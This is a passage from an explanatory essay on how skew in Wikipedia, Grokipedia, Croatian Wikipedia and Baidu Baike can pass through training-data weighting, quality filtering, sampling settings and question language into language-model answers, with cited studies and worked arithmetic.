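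The two sets of embeddings may agree because Wikipedia and OpenAI's corpus both draw on the same news and books. Suppose American newspapers mention one senator mainly in stories about a fraud trial. Wikipedia's editors cite those newspapers, so the senator's name occurs near "fraud" and "guilty" in Wikipedia. OpenAI's corpus presumably contains many of the same newspapers, and perhaps a book about the trial, so the name occurs near those words there too. The embeddings would then agree even if OpenAI had removed every Wikipedia article from its corpus.

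A better test would compare OpenAI's embeddings with a third set, built from news and books without Wikipedia. If these matched just as well, the original correlation would not be evidence that Wikipedia had any influence of its own. Training the same model with and without Wikipedia would be a stronger test, but no outsider can do this with OpenAI's corpus.

OpenAI's embedding product is also separate from the model that writes ChatGPT's replies, so a match with it is weak evidence of what ChatGPT will write. Rozado notes that base models show no strong ideological preferences on political tests, while assistants do after post-training. If the politics of the training text were the main cause of these preferences, we would expect base models to show them too, although base models are hard to test reliably.

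### Which newspapers the articles cite

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025, promising to "purge out the propaganda" that Musk sees in Wikipedia. The company's language model, Grok, writes the encyclopedia's articles. Researchers can now compare Wikipedia with a second encyclopedia, but Musk has strong views about what that comparison should show.

The most careful comparison of sources is *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, by Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026). They found Grokipedia counterparts for 17,790 of English Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles and compared each pair using eight measures of similarity in wording, meaning and style.

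The article pairs fell into two distinct groups. In 34% of them, the two articles were very similar. In the other 66%, Grok had heavily rewritten the Wikipedia article. The rewritten versions were longer (8,983 words on average against 6,915) and harder to read, and they had fewer references per thousand words (21 against 35).

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia and found that Grokipedia cites twice as many sources per article. This may partly reflect the many obscure subjects in the comparison, on which Wikipedia's articles are short.

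To measure political lean, Mohammadi and Yasseri used existing scores for news outlets, based on the politics of people who share their stories on social media. They averaged the scores of the outlets each article cites, then subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's. Articles that were very similar in both encyclopedias showed almost no difference. Those that Grokipedia had rewritten cited more right-leaning outlets on average, especially on religion, history, and literature and art. But many individual articles moved left, and the news outlets Grokipedia cites most are still predominantly left-leaning.

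"Neutral" here means an outlet in the middle of the scale, and that middle depends on who shares news on social media. The scores also treat all citations alike. Citing the New York Times for a football result shifts an article's score as far left as citing it for a verdict on a president. Most books, journals and government documents have no score. In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, an earlier version of the study, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) acknowledge that their text comparisons do not measure accuracy or political framing either.

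Even a precise measure of the shift would not show which encyclopedia is fairer. That depends on whether Wikipedia relies too heavily on left-leaning newspapers, in which case Grokipedia's sources are a partial correction rather than a distortion. Wikipedia's editors rate the reliability of many outlets, and Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cites a larger share of outlets that these editors consider unreliable. Critics of Wikipedia think the ratings are themselves slanted, so they are unlikely to accept them as a standard. But a separate set of reliability scores gave the same result, which makes the finding harder to dismiss.

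### How the two encyclopedias describe politicians

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the wording of Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, estimated how likely each sentence's author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between these two estimates. For example, Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law in 2019 that banned most abortions after about six weeks. Wikipedia reports the signing plainly, while Grokipedia begins its sentence by calling him "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier estimated the probability of a conservative author as close to zero for Wikipedia's sentence and close to one for Grokipedia's.

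In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats. Koch and Posztos compared the biographies with a score that places members of Congress from left to right according to how they vote. On both encyclopedias, the more conservative a politician's votes, the more conservative the biography's author seemed. This effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia, which explains the gap between the parties better than favouritism towards Republicans does.

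For a politician with ideology score x, Grokipedia's lean differed from Wikipedia's by about 0.067 + 0.227x. This is a shift of about 0.18 to the right for a politician well to the right (x = 0.5), and about 0.05 to the left for one at x = −0.5. So Grokipedia makes conservatives sound more conservative and liberals more liberal, and adds a smaller shift to the right for everyone. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may describe each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. This would fit an earlier finding in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) that Grokipedia's articles on politics are more flattering than Wikipedia's and put less emphasis on controversy.

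Koch and Posztos point out that the classifier cannot distinguish an author who takes a side from one who accurately describes a politician's positions. A neutral biography of a very conservative senator will mention many conservative positions, which probably explains at least part of the pattern on Wikipedia.

Neither encyclopedia can serve as a neutral standard for the other. If Grokipedia's articles are positive about everyone, Wikipedia's will look negative by comparison, even if they are fair. The comparison may matter beyond reputation, since AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026.

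### How a few people captured Croatian Wikipedia

Averages over thousands of articles can reveal a mild lean, but the worst documented case of slant on Wikipedia, in the Croatian edition, could be detected without statistics. A small group of administrators controlled that edition from at least 2011 to 2020 and filled it with far-right history, according to *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023).

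One example is the article on Jasenovac, a Second World War concentration camp. The Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state, ran the camp. Their regime massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish editions all called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian edition called it a collection and labour camp. It also gave equal weight to historians' estimates of the number of victims and the much lower estimates of Holocaust deniers.

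Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 Wikipedia editors and officials to learn how this happened. Two roles were crucial: "bureaucrats", who can appoint administrators, and "checkusers", who can see technical data that may reveal one person running several accounts. The founders of the Croatian edition gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and for a time one of their successors was practically the only active bureaucrat. Another leading administrator appointed friends to the remaining posts, including two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated account data. The group agreed its positions in private chats and then presented them on Wikipedia as settled. Its members reversed opponents' edits and blocked the people who made them, which left fewer editors to object later.

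Serbian Wikipedia avoided capture, although it was about as old and as large as the Croatian edition and faced similar nationalist pressure. One of its founders told the researchers that he had made people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats after two, so many independent people held powers that a few friends monopolised on the Croatian edition. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two editions and on memories of events more than a decade old. Serbian Wikipedia still had some slant. For example, an early version of its article on the 1995 massacre of Bosniaks at Srebrenica played down the killings.

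The Wikimedia Foundation published its own assessment in 2021, written by an anonymous outside expert. The expert called the case "project capture" and put part of the blame on a 2003 decision to start separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions. Speakers of these languages can understand one another, so the split let editors sort themselves by political outlook and removed people who would have disagreed. According to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in the volunteers' newspaper, the expert recommended that the communities choose their administrators jointly and consider merging the editions again. The expert also warned that the banned administrators might return under new names.

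Editors had been complaining about Croatian Wikipedia since about 2007, and volunteers did most of the work of removing the administrators in 2020. Jan Eissfeldt, the Wikimedia Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted to Smallbones that the foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks". A developer who trained a model on a 2019 copy of the Croatian edition would have included its false account of Jasenovac. No state had imposed that account, whereas the Chinese state does impose its version of events on the encyclopedia Baidu Baike. English Wikipedia is much harder to capture in this way. An official with powers across all editions told Kharazian and colleagues that it has long-established centres of power that a private group would struggle to overthrow.

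### The public dispute over neutrality

Larry Sanger, the Wikipedia co-founder who drafted its 2002 neutrality policy, thinks the people in those established positions are the problem. In *I Co-Founded Wikipedia. Now I'm Banned for Life* (2026), he writes that "ideologues and shills" took the site over. He calls its outlook "GASP", for globalist, academic, secular and progressive.

In 2025 Sanger proposed reforms in a document called the Nine Theses. He wants Wikipedia to abolish its blacklists of sources, allow competing articles on the same subject, restore the original neutrality policy and stop banning editors indefinitely. He would also make the most powerful administrators reveal their real names. Some of this is a serious reply to the studies above, because an article can represent its permitted sources perfectly and still be slanted if editors exclude right-leaning newspapers as unreliable.

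In June 2026 Sanger proposed WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, an editors' group with some of the same aims. He posted a link on social media to the page where editors were discussing it. Wikipedia forbids "canvassing", which means notifying people selectively to influence a decision. Within days, a member of its arbitration committee banned him indefinitely for canvassing and for not being there to build an encyclopedia. Many editors also worried that he was calling for people to expose editors' identities. Sanger denies all of this. He told Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, that he never asked his followers to take his side, and called the process a "kangaroo court".

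Gustafson defends the ban. She stresses that Sanger was free to propose the group, and that the rule against canvassing protects open discussion, because other editors cannot see or check invitations sent outside Wikipedia. She also argues more broadly that the existing rules already let an editor correct a biased article by finding better sources, though this takes patience. Yasseri (2025), in *Grokipedia*, accepts that Wikipedia inherits the biases of the press and universities it cites, but argues that readers can at least see its disputes in the edit histories and discussion pages, whereas they cannot see how Grok chose its words.

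We can infer little from the ban about whether the articles are slanted, because a fair encyclopedia could ban a co-founder for breaking its rules, and a slanted one could use the same rules to remove a critic.

The bitterest arguments are about the Middle East. Sanger complains that Wikipedia has an article titled "Gaza genocide" and puts Israel's side deep inside it. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder and usually its defender, partly agrees. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that in a CNN interview in November 2025, Wales called the article one of the worst he had seen in a long time. The article stated as fact that Israel was intentionally destroying the Palestinian people in Gaza. Wales wanted it to begin by noting that governments, charities and legal bodies have both made and rejected the accusation of genocide.

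Editors were furious, partly because they had spent a great deal of time weighing the evidence. One told Wales, who has no special authority over articles, to "Show your homework and argue your position". The committed editors whom Wilmot interviewed did not consider themselves very political, and said they were loyal to policies, facts and methods.

In 2025 US House Republicans demanded information about the editors behind Wikipedia's coverage of Israel and the Palestinians, Gustafson reports. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation into alleged bias and manipulation, according to 710 WOR's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026), but the existence of an investigation is not evidence of slant. Gustafson fears that exposing editors would threaten their intellectual freedom. It could also discourage volunteers from working on contested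 subjects, where articles seem to need many revisions. The Wikimedia Foundation leaves decisions about content to the volunteers, and its staff rarely intervene in how an edition governs itself.

The Gaza dispute is partly about which definition of neutrality to use. The article that Wales criticised would clearly fail Sanger's 2002 policy, which barred editors from even implying that one side was right. Under the current policy, which goes by the weight of reliable sources, editors can defend stating genocide as fact if those sources overwhelmingly agree, but Wales can object if the governments and courts that disagree deserve substantial weight.

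## How a skew in text can become a skew in answers

When developers train a model on Wikipedia and web text, they repeat some sources, discard most web pages, and adjust the model until its predictions fit the remaining text. The trained model then turns its predictions into answers. A skew in the text can grow, shrink or disappear at each of these steps, and for several of them simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much it changes.

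### Repeating Wikipedia

Upweighting a source means training a model on it more often than its size alone would warrant. The best-known case is GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020 that preceded ChatGPT. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), English Wikipedia made up 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens OpenAI had from five sources, or 0.6%, but OpenAI drew 3% of the training text from it. Over 300 billion tokens, training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the Common Crawl web pages only 0.44 times, so a typical Wikipedia sentence appeared nearly eight times as often as one from the crawl. Repetition can make a model memorise text, and OpenAI accepted a little of this in exchange for better training text.

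Microsoft and NVIDIA did much the same two years later. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), Wikipedia makes up 4.8% of the training mix, and the model goes through it 3.2 times.

These figures are a poor guide to newer models. Training corpora have grown from hundreds of billions of tokens to tens of trillions, while Wikipedia has grown much more slowly. It supplied 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's main training mix, the same share as in the developers' starting pool, so they did not give it extra weight. On average, training covered only about two-thirds of the available Wikipedia text. Ettinger and colleagues explain that a small source, however good, may have little effect among trillions of tokens, and that they prefer to save such sources for a later stage.

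The developers of Soofi S, a German and English model paid for by the German government, did upweight Wikipedia. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists every source with its size and number of repetitions. The developers planned five passes through English Wikipedia in the main phase of training, or 50 billion tokens. This is far more Wikipedia text than GPT-3 had, but only 0.22% of a pool of 23 trillion tokens. Training used about 20 trillion of these, so the actual number of passes was a little over four. A shorter second phase added two more passes, and a brief third phase then prepared the model for very long texts.

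| Model and phase | Year | Wikipedia's share of training text (%) | Passes through Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Soofi S, main phase | 2026 | 0.22 | about 4 |
| Soofi S, second phase | 2026 | 0.32 | about 2 |

(The Soofi S figures are for English Wikipedia only.)

Some developers also save more of their Wikipedia text for the end. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 models in two phases, the first for variety and the second mainly on sources it considers high-quality, with Wikipedia as its named example. The switch came 94% of the way through training in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and 80% of the way through in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes a larger model. According to Droste and colleagues, Wikipedia's share of the smaller model's training text rose only from 0.6% to 1.3%.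 Timing may matter as well as quantity, because the adjustments to the model get smaller towards the end of training, but less text follows to undo them.

The published figures for Wikipedia's share of training data leave out text that language models have generated from Wikipedia. NVIDIA had a language model rewrite English Wikipedia's articles for clarity, after removing their reference lists. Olmo 3's developers had a model write reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. These supplied 3 billion of the 100 billion tokens in the stage after pretraining, slightly more than the 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia text in pretraining.

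SYNTH, a dataset used to train Soofi S, contains over 41 billion words of artificial text generated from just 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, or about 700,000 words per article. In the main phase of Soofi S's training, the English part of SYNTH supplied 120 billion tokens, more than twice as many as English Wikipedia did. Rewriting may change an article's tone, so editorial slant could be lost. Coverage imbalance is more likely to survive, because a town missing from the chosen articles will also be missing from the texts made from them.

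Other developers give Wikipedia no special treatment. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained without a separate copy of Wikipedia and with each source weighted in proportion to its size, so any Wikipedia text in the corpus came in with the other web pages. By contrast, Wikipedia can be a main source for a model in a single language. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model trained on only three sources: web pages, legal documents and the Portuguese Wikipedia. Small experimental models in English also tend to follow the older practice of giving Wikipedia a larger share. The one in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) got 6% of its tokens from Wikipedia, 150 times the share in Olmo 3's pretraining.

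*Manacá-1B* cites earlier research that found that repeating text is nearly as effective as adding new text for up to about four passes, after which the benefit falls off. Four passes through Wikipedia should therefore have almost the same effect as one pass through an encyclopedia four times as long with the same gaps and slant.

### Filtering the web

Wikipedia has also influenced which other pages a model learns from. A quality filter is a program that scores web pages and keeps those resembling text that its makers consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI compared pages from Common Crawl with reference texts that included Wikipedia. This filtering and the removal of duplicates cut 45 terabytes of web text to 0.57 terabytes.

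OpenAI did not release the filter, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. They gave a simple classifier 80 million words each from Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted as examples of good text. They also gave it 240 million words of unfiltered Common Crawl for contrast. The classifier learned which words and short phrases distinguish the two groups, and it uses them to estimate the probability that a new text belongs with the good examples. It correctly sorted about 92% of text it had not seen before.

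Among the good examples taken from pages shared on Reddit, the largest sources were Western news outlets: the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times. 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents.

To find out whose writing the filter tends to select, the researchers needed the same kind of text from people of different backgrounds. They chose American high school newspapers because they could use each school's address to look up census data on its neighbourhood. Their collection has 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, published between 2010 and 2019.

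Schools got higher scores if they were larger or in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was modest by itself. The average score rose by one percentage point for every doubling of local house prices, every quadrupling of the number of pupils, every 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree, or every 14-point rise in the share of people living in towns and cities.

The effects add up, however. Suppose one school has 2,000 pupils and is in a wholly urban county, where a typical house costs $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees. Another has 250 pupils and is in a wholly rural county, where a typical house costs $100,000 and 15% of adults have degrees. On the study's figures, the urban school's articles would score about 14 points higher on average, with nearly half of the gap due to its urban location. Individual schools vary widely around these averages, since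 all the measured factors together explained only 14% of the differences between schools.

Scores were also higher in counties that lean Democratic. This is a simple correlation, and such counties tend to be urban and well educated, which probably explains much of it.

Subject and style had larger effects than geography. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, while doubling its length raised it by 9. A pupil's short first-person account of a flood in her own town is therefore at a disadvantage compared with a long agency report on the same flood.

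The filter does not seem to favour accurate text, which makes it harder to defend. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. When they scored 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign learners, the scores depended far more on the essay question than on the examiners' grade. Essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about whether to travel in a group, perhaps because the travel question invited personal stories.

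These scores were all given to writing by American teenagers. The researchers did not train a model on the filtered text, and their study can't show how the filter treats writing from Kenya or India. *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) came closer to showing how filters treat writing from different places. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million web pages on which website creators describe themselves, worked out the creators' interests, social roles and locations, and ran ten filters over the pages. Some of the quality filters acted much like topic filters. Programs meant only to detect English also overlooked some English pages from certain parts of the world. Olmo 3's developers used a similar detector to remove pages in other languages, and may also have lost some pages in African or Asian varieties of English.

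Newer filters mostly use a different standard for good text. FineWeb-Edu, a popular web collection, keeps pages with educational value. Its makers had a language model rate several hundred thousand pages for their usefulness in teaching schoolchildren, then trained a small, fast classifier to imitate the ratings. The Olmo 3 team's examples of good text were conversations with chatbots, collections of instructions with answers, and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Much of this example text came from earlier language models, so patterns in those models' output now influence which human writing the next models learn from.

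These filters favour educational text, so they probably favour pages that explain things in an impersonal, orderly way, as Wikipedia does. But they don't directly reward resemblance to Wikipedia, and the results from the school newspapers may not hold for them. Filters can also misjudge text translated from other languages. NVIDIA translated pages from nine languages into English and kept those that its filters scored well. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that the high-scoring pages included advertisements and everyday conversations. A further check removed 10.6% of the translated text.

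Developers have also begun to use quality scores to decide how many times a model trains on a page. Soofi S's developers trained it three times on most of NVIDIA's top tier of web pages and once on the next tier. They left out the tier below that, which contains more than 4 trillion tokens. In an example Ettinger and colleagues give for Olmo 3, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. With this method, a fairly small difference in score can determine whether the model trains on an account of an event seven times or never.

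### Learning the average

Training makes the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the weighted text. Suppose that passages about medieval astronomy keep reaching a point where the writer is about to name an astronomer, either a Western or a non-Western one. On Wikipedia the name is Western 80% of the time, and in all other text it is Western 50% of the time. If Wikipedia supplies 3% of the text on this topic, the overall frequency of Western names is

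0.03 × 80% + 0.97 × 50% = 50.9%.

If Wikipedia supplies 40% of it, the frequency is

0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 50% = 62%.

In the second case, a model that always gives Western names a probability of 50% has an average error of 0.693 by the measure used in pretraining. At 80%, Wikipedia's own figure, the error is 0.750. The error is lowest, at 0.664, when the probability is exactly 62%, the weighted average. Because training reduces this error, it pulls the model towards 62%, whether or not that figure is historically fair.

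Wikipedia's effect on a model's answers about a topic depends on its share of the text on that topic, which can be very different from its share of the whole corpus. In a hypothetical corpus that includes Wikipedia five times, its articles on a popular American sport might contain 600,000 tokens, or 3 million after repetition, while other websites contain 97 million tokens about the sport. Wikipedia would then supply 3% of the text on that topic. Its articles on the astronomers of Timbuktu might contain 20,000 tokens, or 100,000 after repetition, and the rest of the corpus only 150,000. Wikipedia would supply 40% of the text on those astronomers, even if it made up only 0.2% of the whole corpus.

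Wikipedia is therefore likely to have the most influence on subjects that little else online covers, and these are often where it has the fewest editors and the least reliable articles. A model learns about an American president from so much news and commentary that Wikipedia's tone may hardly matter, unless the news has the same tone. The corpus reports above do not break down Wikipedia's share by topic, so its influence on any particular answer is still guesswork. Researchers could measure the share for each topic in an open corpus such as Olmo 3's.

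The example also assumes that the rest of the text is independent of Wikipedia, which is a simplification. Bloggers, journalists and pupils paraphrase Wikipedia, and removing duplicates catches exact and near copies but not free retellings. Some of the other text may therefore share Wikipedia's slant, or it may be skewed for other reasons. If the other text named Western astronomers 75% of the time, a 3% share for Wikipedia would raise the average only from 75% to 75.15%, so removing Wikipedia would change almost nothing.

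Averages work less well for subjects with very little text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rarely mentioned facts, argues that such facts produce few adjustments during training, and that adjustments from more common text then tend to overwrite them. The model can often reduce its error more by learning a general pattern than by learning a rare fact. If asked about an obscure man born in eighteenth-century France, it may say he was a peasant, because most people there were.

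A gap in coverage can skew an answer even if every sentence in the corpus is fair. A model with hardly any text about a particular town in Chad will probably describe it using whatever is common in text about Chad or Africa, which may be drought and conflict. The description will be fluent and give the reader no sign that it is a guess. The review also describes a test on public holidays, in which models accurately ranked American holidays by popularity but did substantially worse for regions with less text online, including sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

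### From a small lean to a fixed answer

A model assigns a probability to each possible option, and the software that runs it chooses one. If the software chooses at random in proportion to the probabilities, a model that gives Western astronomers a 62% probability will name one in about 62 answers out of 100, and the answers will be as skewed as the training text.

But researchers often have the software choose the most probable option every time, to make their results repeatable. All 100 answers will then be Western, even if the lean is only 50.9%, so the results look the same for a topic where Wikipedia matters a great deal and one where it hardly matters.

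A small change in the text can even reverse every answer. Suppose the text from outside Wikipedia names Western astronomers 49.5% of the time. A model trained on that text alone would always name a non-Western astronomer. Adding Wikipedia as 3% of the text on the topic raises the average to 50.4%, and the model would then always name a Western one.

Commercial chatbots usually use a setting in between, called the temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the 62% probability becomes 73%, and at 0.2 it becomes 92%.

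Many systems also exclude unlikely options. Badhe and colleagues point out that this can remove a correct but rare answer. Suppose a model is choosing a country as an example, and five countries have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%, 6% and 4%. A common rule keeps the most probable options until they add up to 90% and drops the rest. The last two countries together had a 10% chance of being chosen, but under this rule they will never appear in an answer.

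The wording of the question also matters. When a user asks for an overview of medieval astronomy, the model can mention several people, and a 62% lean might lead to an answer with three Western names and two others. If the user instead asks for one name and nothing else, the model has to make a single choice. Surveys and audits often use such instructions because single words are easy to count.

This makes a unanimous result easy to misread. If a model picks the same country in 100 trials out of 100, it may have a very strong association or a negligible one. Researchers can look at the probabilities directly in a model that anyone can download, but with a commercial chatbot they often have to estimate the lean by asking many times at a higher temperature or by varying the question.

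### The language of the question

A model may answer the same question differently in two languages. Arabic sentences in the training text mostly follow other Arabic sentences, so Arabic text has the most influence on how the model continues an Arabic question. Text in other languages still contributes, because the model uses the same parameters for every language. It can learn from English pages that Accra is the capital of Ghana and then state this in Arabic. This transfer is incomplete, and answers are most likely to differ where texts in the two languages disagree, for example on Chinese politics.

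Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac used to call the extermination camp a labour camp. If a model had been trained on the 2019 editions of Wikipedia, that article would have had very little effect on its answers to questions in English. For a question in Croatian, the article could have been a sizeable part of the relevant text, although Croatian books and newspapers online would also have influenced the answer.

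In general, when a language has less text, a single source can make up a larger share of the text on any topic. Wikipedia usually makes up more of the available text in smaller languages. Even in German, which has a great deal of text online, Wikipedia made up 0.4% of the German tokens in the main training phase of Soofi S, compared with 0.2% of the English tokens.

A model asked a question in a local language may still answer from an outside point of view. Arabic Wikipedia had eight times as many articles per inhabitant about Italy as about Egypt, so a model answering a question in Arabic may draw on Arabic text centred on Europe.

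Machine translation adds to the problem. Good German text is scarcer than good English text, so Soofi S's developers used software to translate English web pages. In the mix constructed for the second phase, these translations supplied 571 billion of the 965 billion German tokens, or 59%. Someone who asks the model in German about family life or taxes may get an answer that draws more on American web pages than on text written by Germans. Droste and colleagues tested how well the model answers questions in German, but those tests do not show whose outlook the answers reflect.

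Translating text from other languages into English could make English answers more varied. NVIDIA did this with nine languages: Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Several are spoken far beyond Europe, but none is an African or South Asian language.

Models also perform worse in languages with little text, partly because they split the words into many small pieces. Badhe and colleagues cite studies that found that performance dropped sharply in African languages such as Amharic and Sepedi. Models also did worse on messages in Indian languages when people wrote them in the Latin alphabet, as many do on their phones, rather than in the language's own script, even when the models appeared to have understood the request. Some differences between answers in different languages are therefore errors, and a researcher who compares answers in English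 and Amharic needs to rule these out before attributing a difference to the views expressed in the training text.

### What weakens the effect

The most direct remedy is to add text that leans the other way. In the astronomy example, Wikipedia supplied 40% of the text and the model ended up with a 62% lean toward Western astronomers. If a developer adds writing that names Western astronomers only 20% of the time, they need as much of it as there is Wikipedia text on the topic to bring the average back to 50%. A quarter of that amount, repeated four times, would work nearly as well.

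This is feasible for a narrow topic but much harder for every small town and neglected scholar, and someone has to decide what the right average is. Soofi S shows that developers can shift the balance between languages. Its developers raised German to 7.2% of the main phase and 15.3% of the second, whereas all languages other than English shared 5% in the NVIDIA recipe they started from.

Context in the prompt can override the average pattern in the training text. A user who asks for an astronomer from medieval Baghdad will get very few Western names, even if Western names are more common in the corpus as a whole. If the user pastes in an article, or the chatbot finds one by live search, the answer will depend heavily on that article and less on what the model learned in training. The article may have its own slant, and may well come from Wikipedia.

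Context can also strengthen Wikipedia's influence. A base model learns that different kinds of text continue in different ways. If a prompt looks like the opening of an encyclopedia article, the model's prediction will move towards how a Wikipedia article would continue. Suppose that 90% of the passages with such an opening come from Wikipedia, and that the lean is 80% in Wikipedia and 50% in other text. The expected lean is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%, or 77%, even if Wikipedia supplies only 3% of all the text on the topic. Chatbots often answer factual questions in the same impersonal style as an encyclopedia, but the style alone doesn't show how much of the content comes from Wikipedia.

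Later training can change the skew in a model's answers. A skew learned early in pretraining may fade as trillions of further tokens adjust the same parameters. Developers can also place balancing text near the end of pretraining, when less training remains to overwrite its effect. Post-training can then suppress any skew that remains, or add one that was not in the pretraining text.

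## Experiments that change the training text

Arithmetic can show how a skew in text might pass into a model's answers. To test whether it does, researchers vary the training text and keep everything else the same. Training is expensive, so nearly all of these experiments use models much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Many start from a trained model and train it a little further.

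### Two Chinese encyclopedias

An early study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), compared Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. China has blocked Chinese Wikipedia since May 2015, and most people in mainland China use Baidu Baike instead. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, which made it attractive to people building software that processes Chinese.

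Baidu reviews every edit before publication and makes editors register their real names. On sensitive subjects, such as national leaders and the military, it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", the protests that ended in the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, the site returned an error.

The experiment used word embeddings, the lists of numbers that Rozado later used to compare the names of politicians. Other researchers had already trained a set of embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same program. Yang and Roberts gave each political word an association score equal to its average cosine similarity to a list of positive words minus its average similarity to a list of negative words.

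Suppose that in the Wikipedia embeddings, "democracy" has a similarity of 0.30 to "stability" and 0.20 to "prosperity", but 0.20 to "chaos" and 0.10 to "decline". Its score is its average similarity to the positive words minus its average similarity to the negative ones, or 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. In the Baidu Baike embeddings, the similarities are 0.22 and 0.18 to the positive words and 0.24 and 0.16 to the negative ones, so the score is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, which is 0.10 lower. To get an effect size, the researchers average these gaps over all the words for a concept and divide by the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how much they vary. If the average gap is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.20, the effect size is −0.5. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, whether positive or negative.

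They used two pairs of word lists. One pair follows the themes of Chinese propaganda and sets words for stability and prosperity against words for chaos and decline. The other is a general dictionary of praise and criticism. Negative numbers in the table mean that Baidu Baike's associations were less favourable than Wikipedia's.

| Subject | Effect size, propaganda words | Effect size, general words |
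|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Protests and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Dissidents | −0.91 | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |

Most of the results matched Yang and Roberts's predictions. Baidu Baike associated freedom less with stability and prosperity, but its general portrayal of freedom was no more negative. A text can associate freedom with disorder without calling it bad, so the results depend heavily on the choice of word list.

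On the propaganda list, the dissidents fared much worse on Baidu Baike, as predicted, but on the general list they fared better. The researchers attribute the unexpected result to Baidu Baike containing too little about the dissidents. They counted the pages that link to each of 18 people the party denounces, and Wikipedia had more for two-thirds of them, despite being much smaller. If censors remove almost every mention of a dissident, a program has little unfavourable text to learn from. Heavy censorship can then look like fairness on a measure of tone, which is a good reason to measure coverage too.

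The second half of the study tested whether these associations affect decisions. The researchers labelled about 5,000 ordinary Chinese news headlines by hand as positive, negative or neutral, and trained classifiers on the positive and negative ones. The versions of each classifier differed only in their embeddings. The researchers then tested the classifiers on thousands of headlines containing the political words. The simplest kind of classifier was right 76.83% of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 76.29% with Wikipedia's. The most accurate kind was right 82.84% of the time with Baidu Baike's and 81.60% with Wikipedia's.

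The errors were different, though. One headline read "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does", quoting Taiwan's president at the time. People labelled it positive, and so did the classifier with Wikipedia's embeddings, but the one with Baidu Baike's labelled it negative. The Wikipedia version also mistakenly gave a positive label to a headline about whether freedom was to blame for "cancel culture" in the West, which people and the Baidu Baike version labelled negative. On average, Baidu Baike's embeddings made the classifier rate headlines about freedom and protest more negatively, and those about people the party praises more positively. There was no reliable difference for headlines about surveillance, social control, the party itself or historical events.

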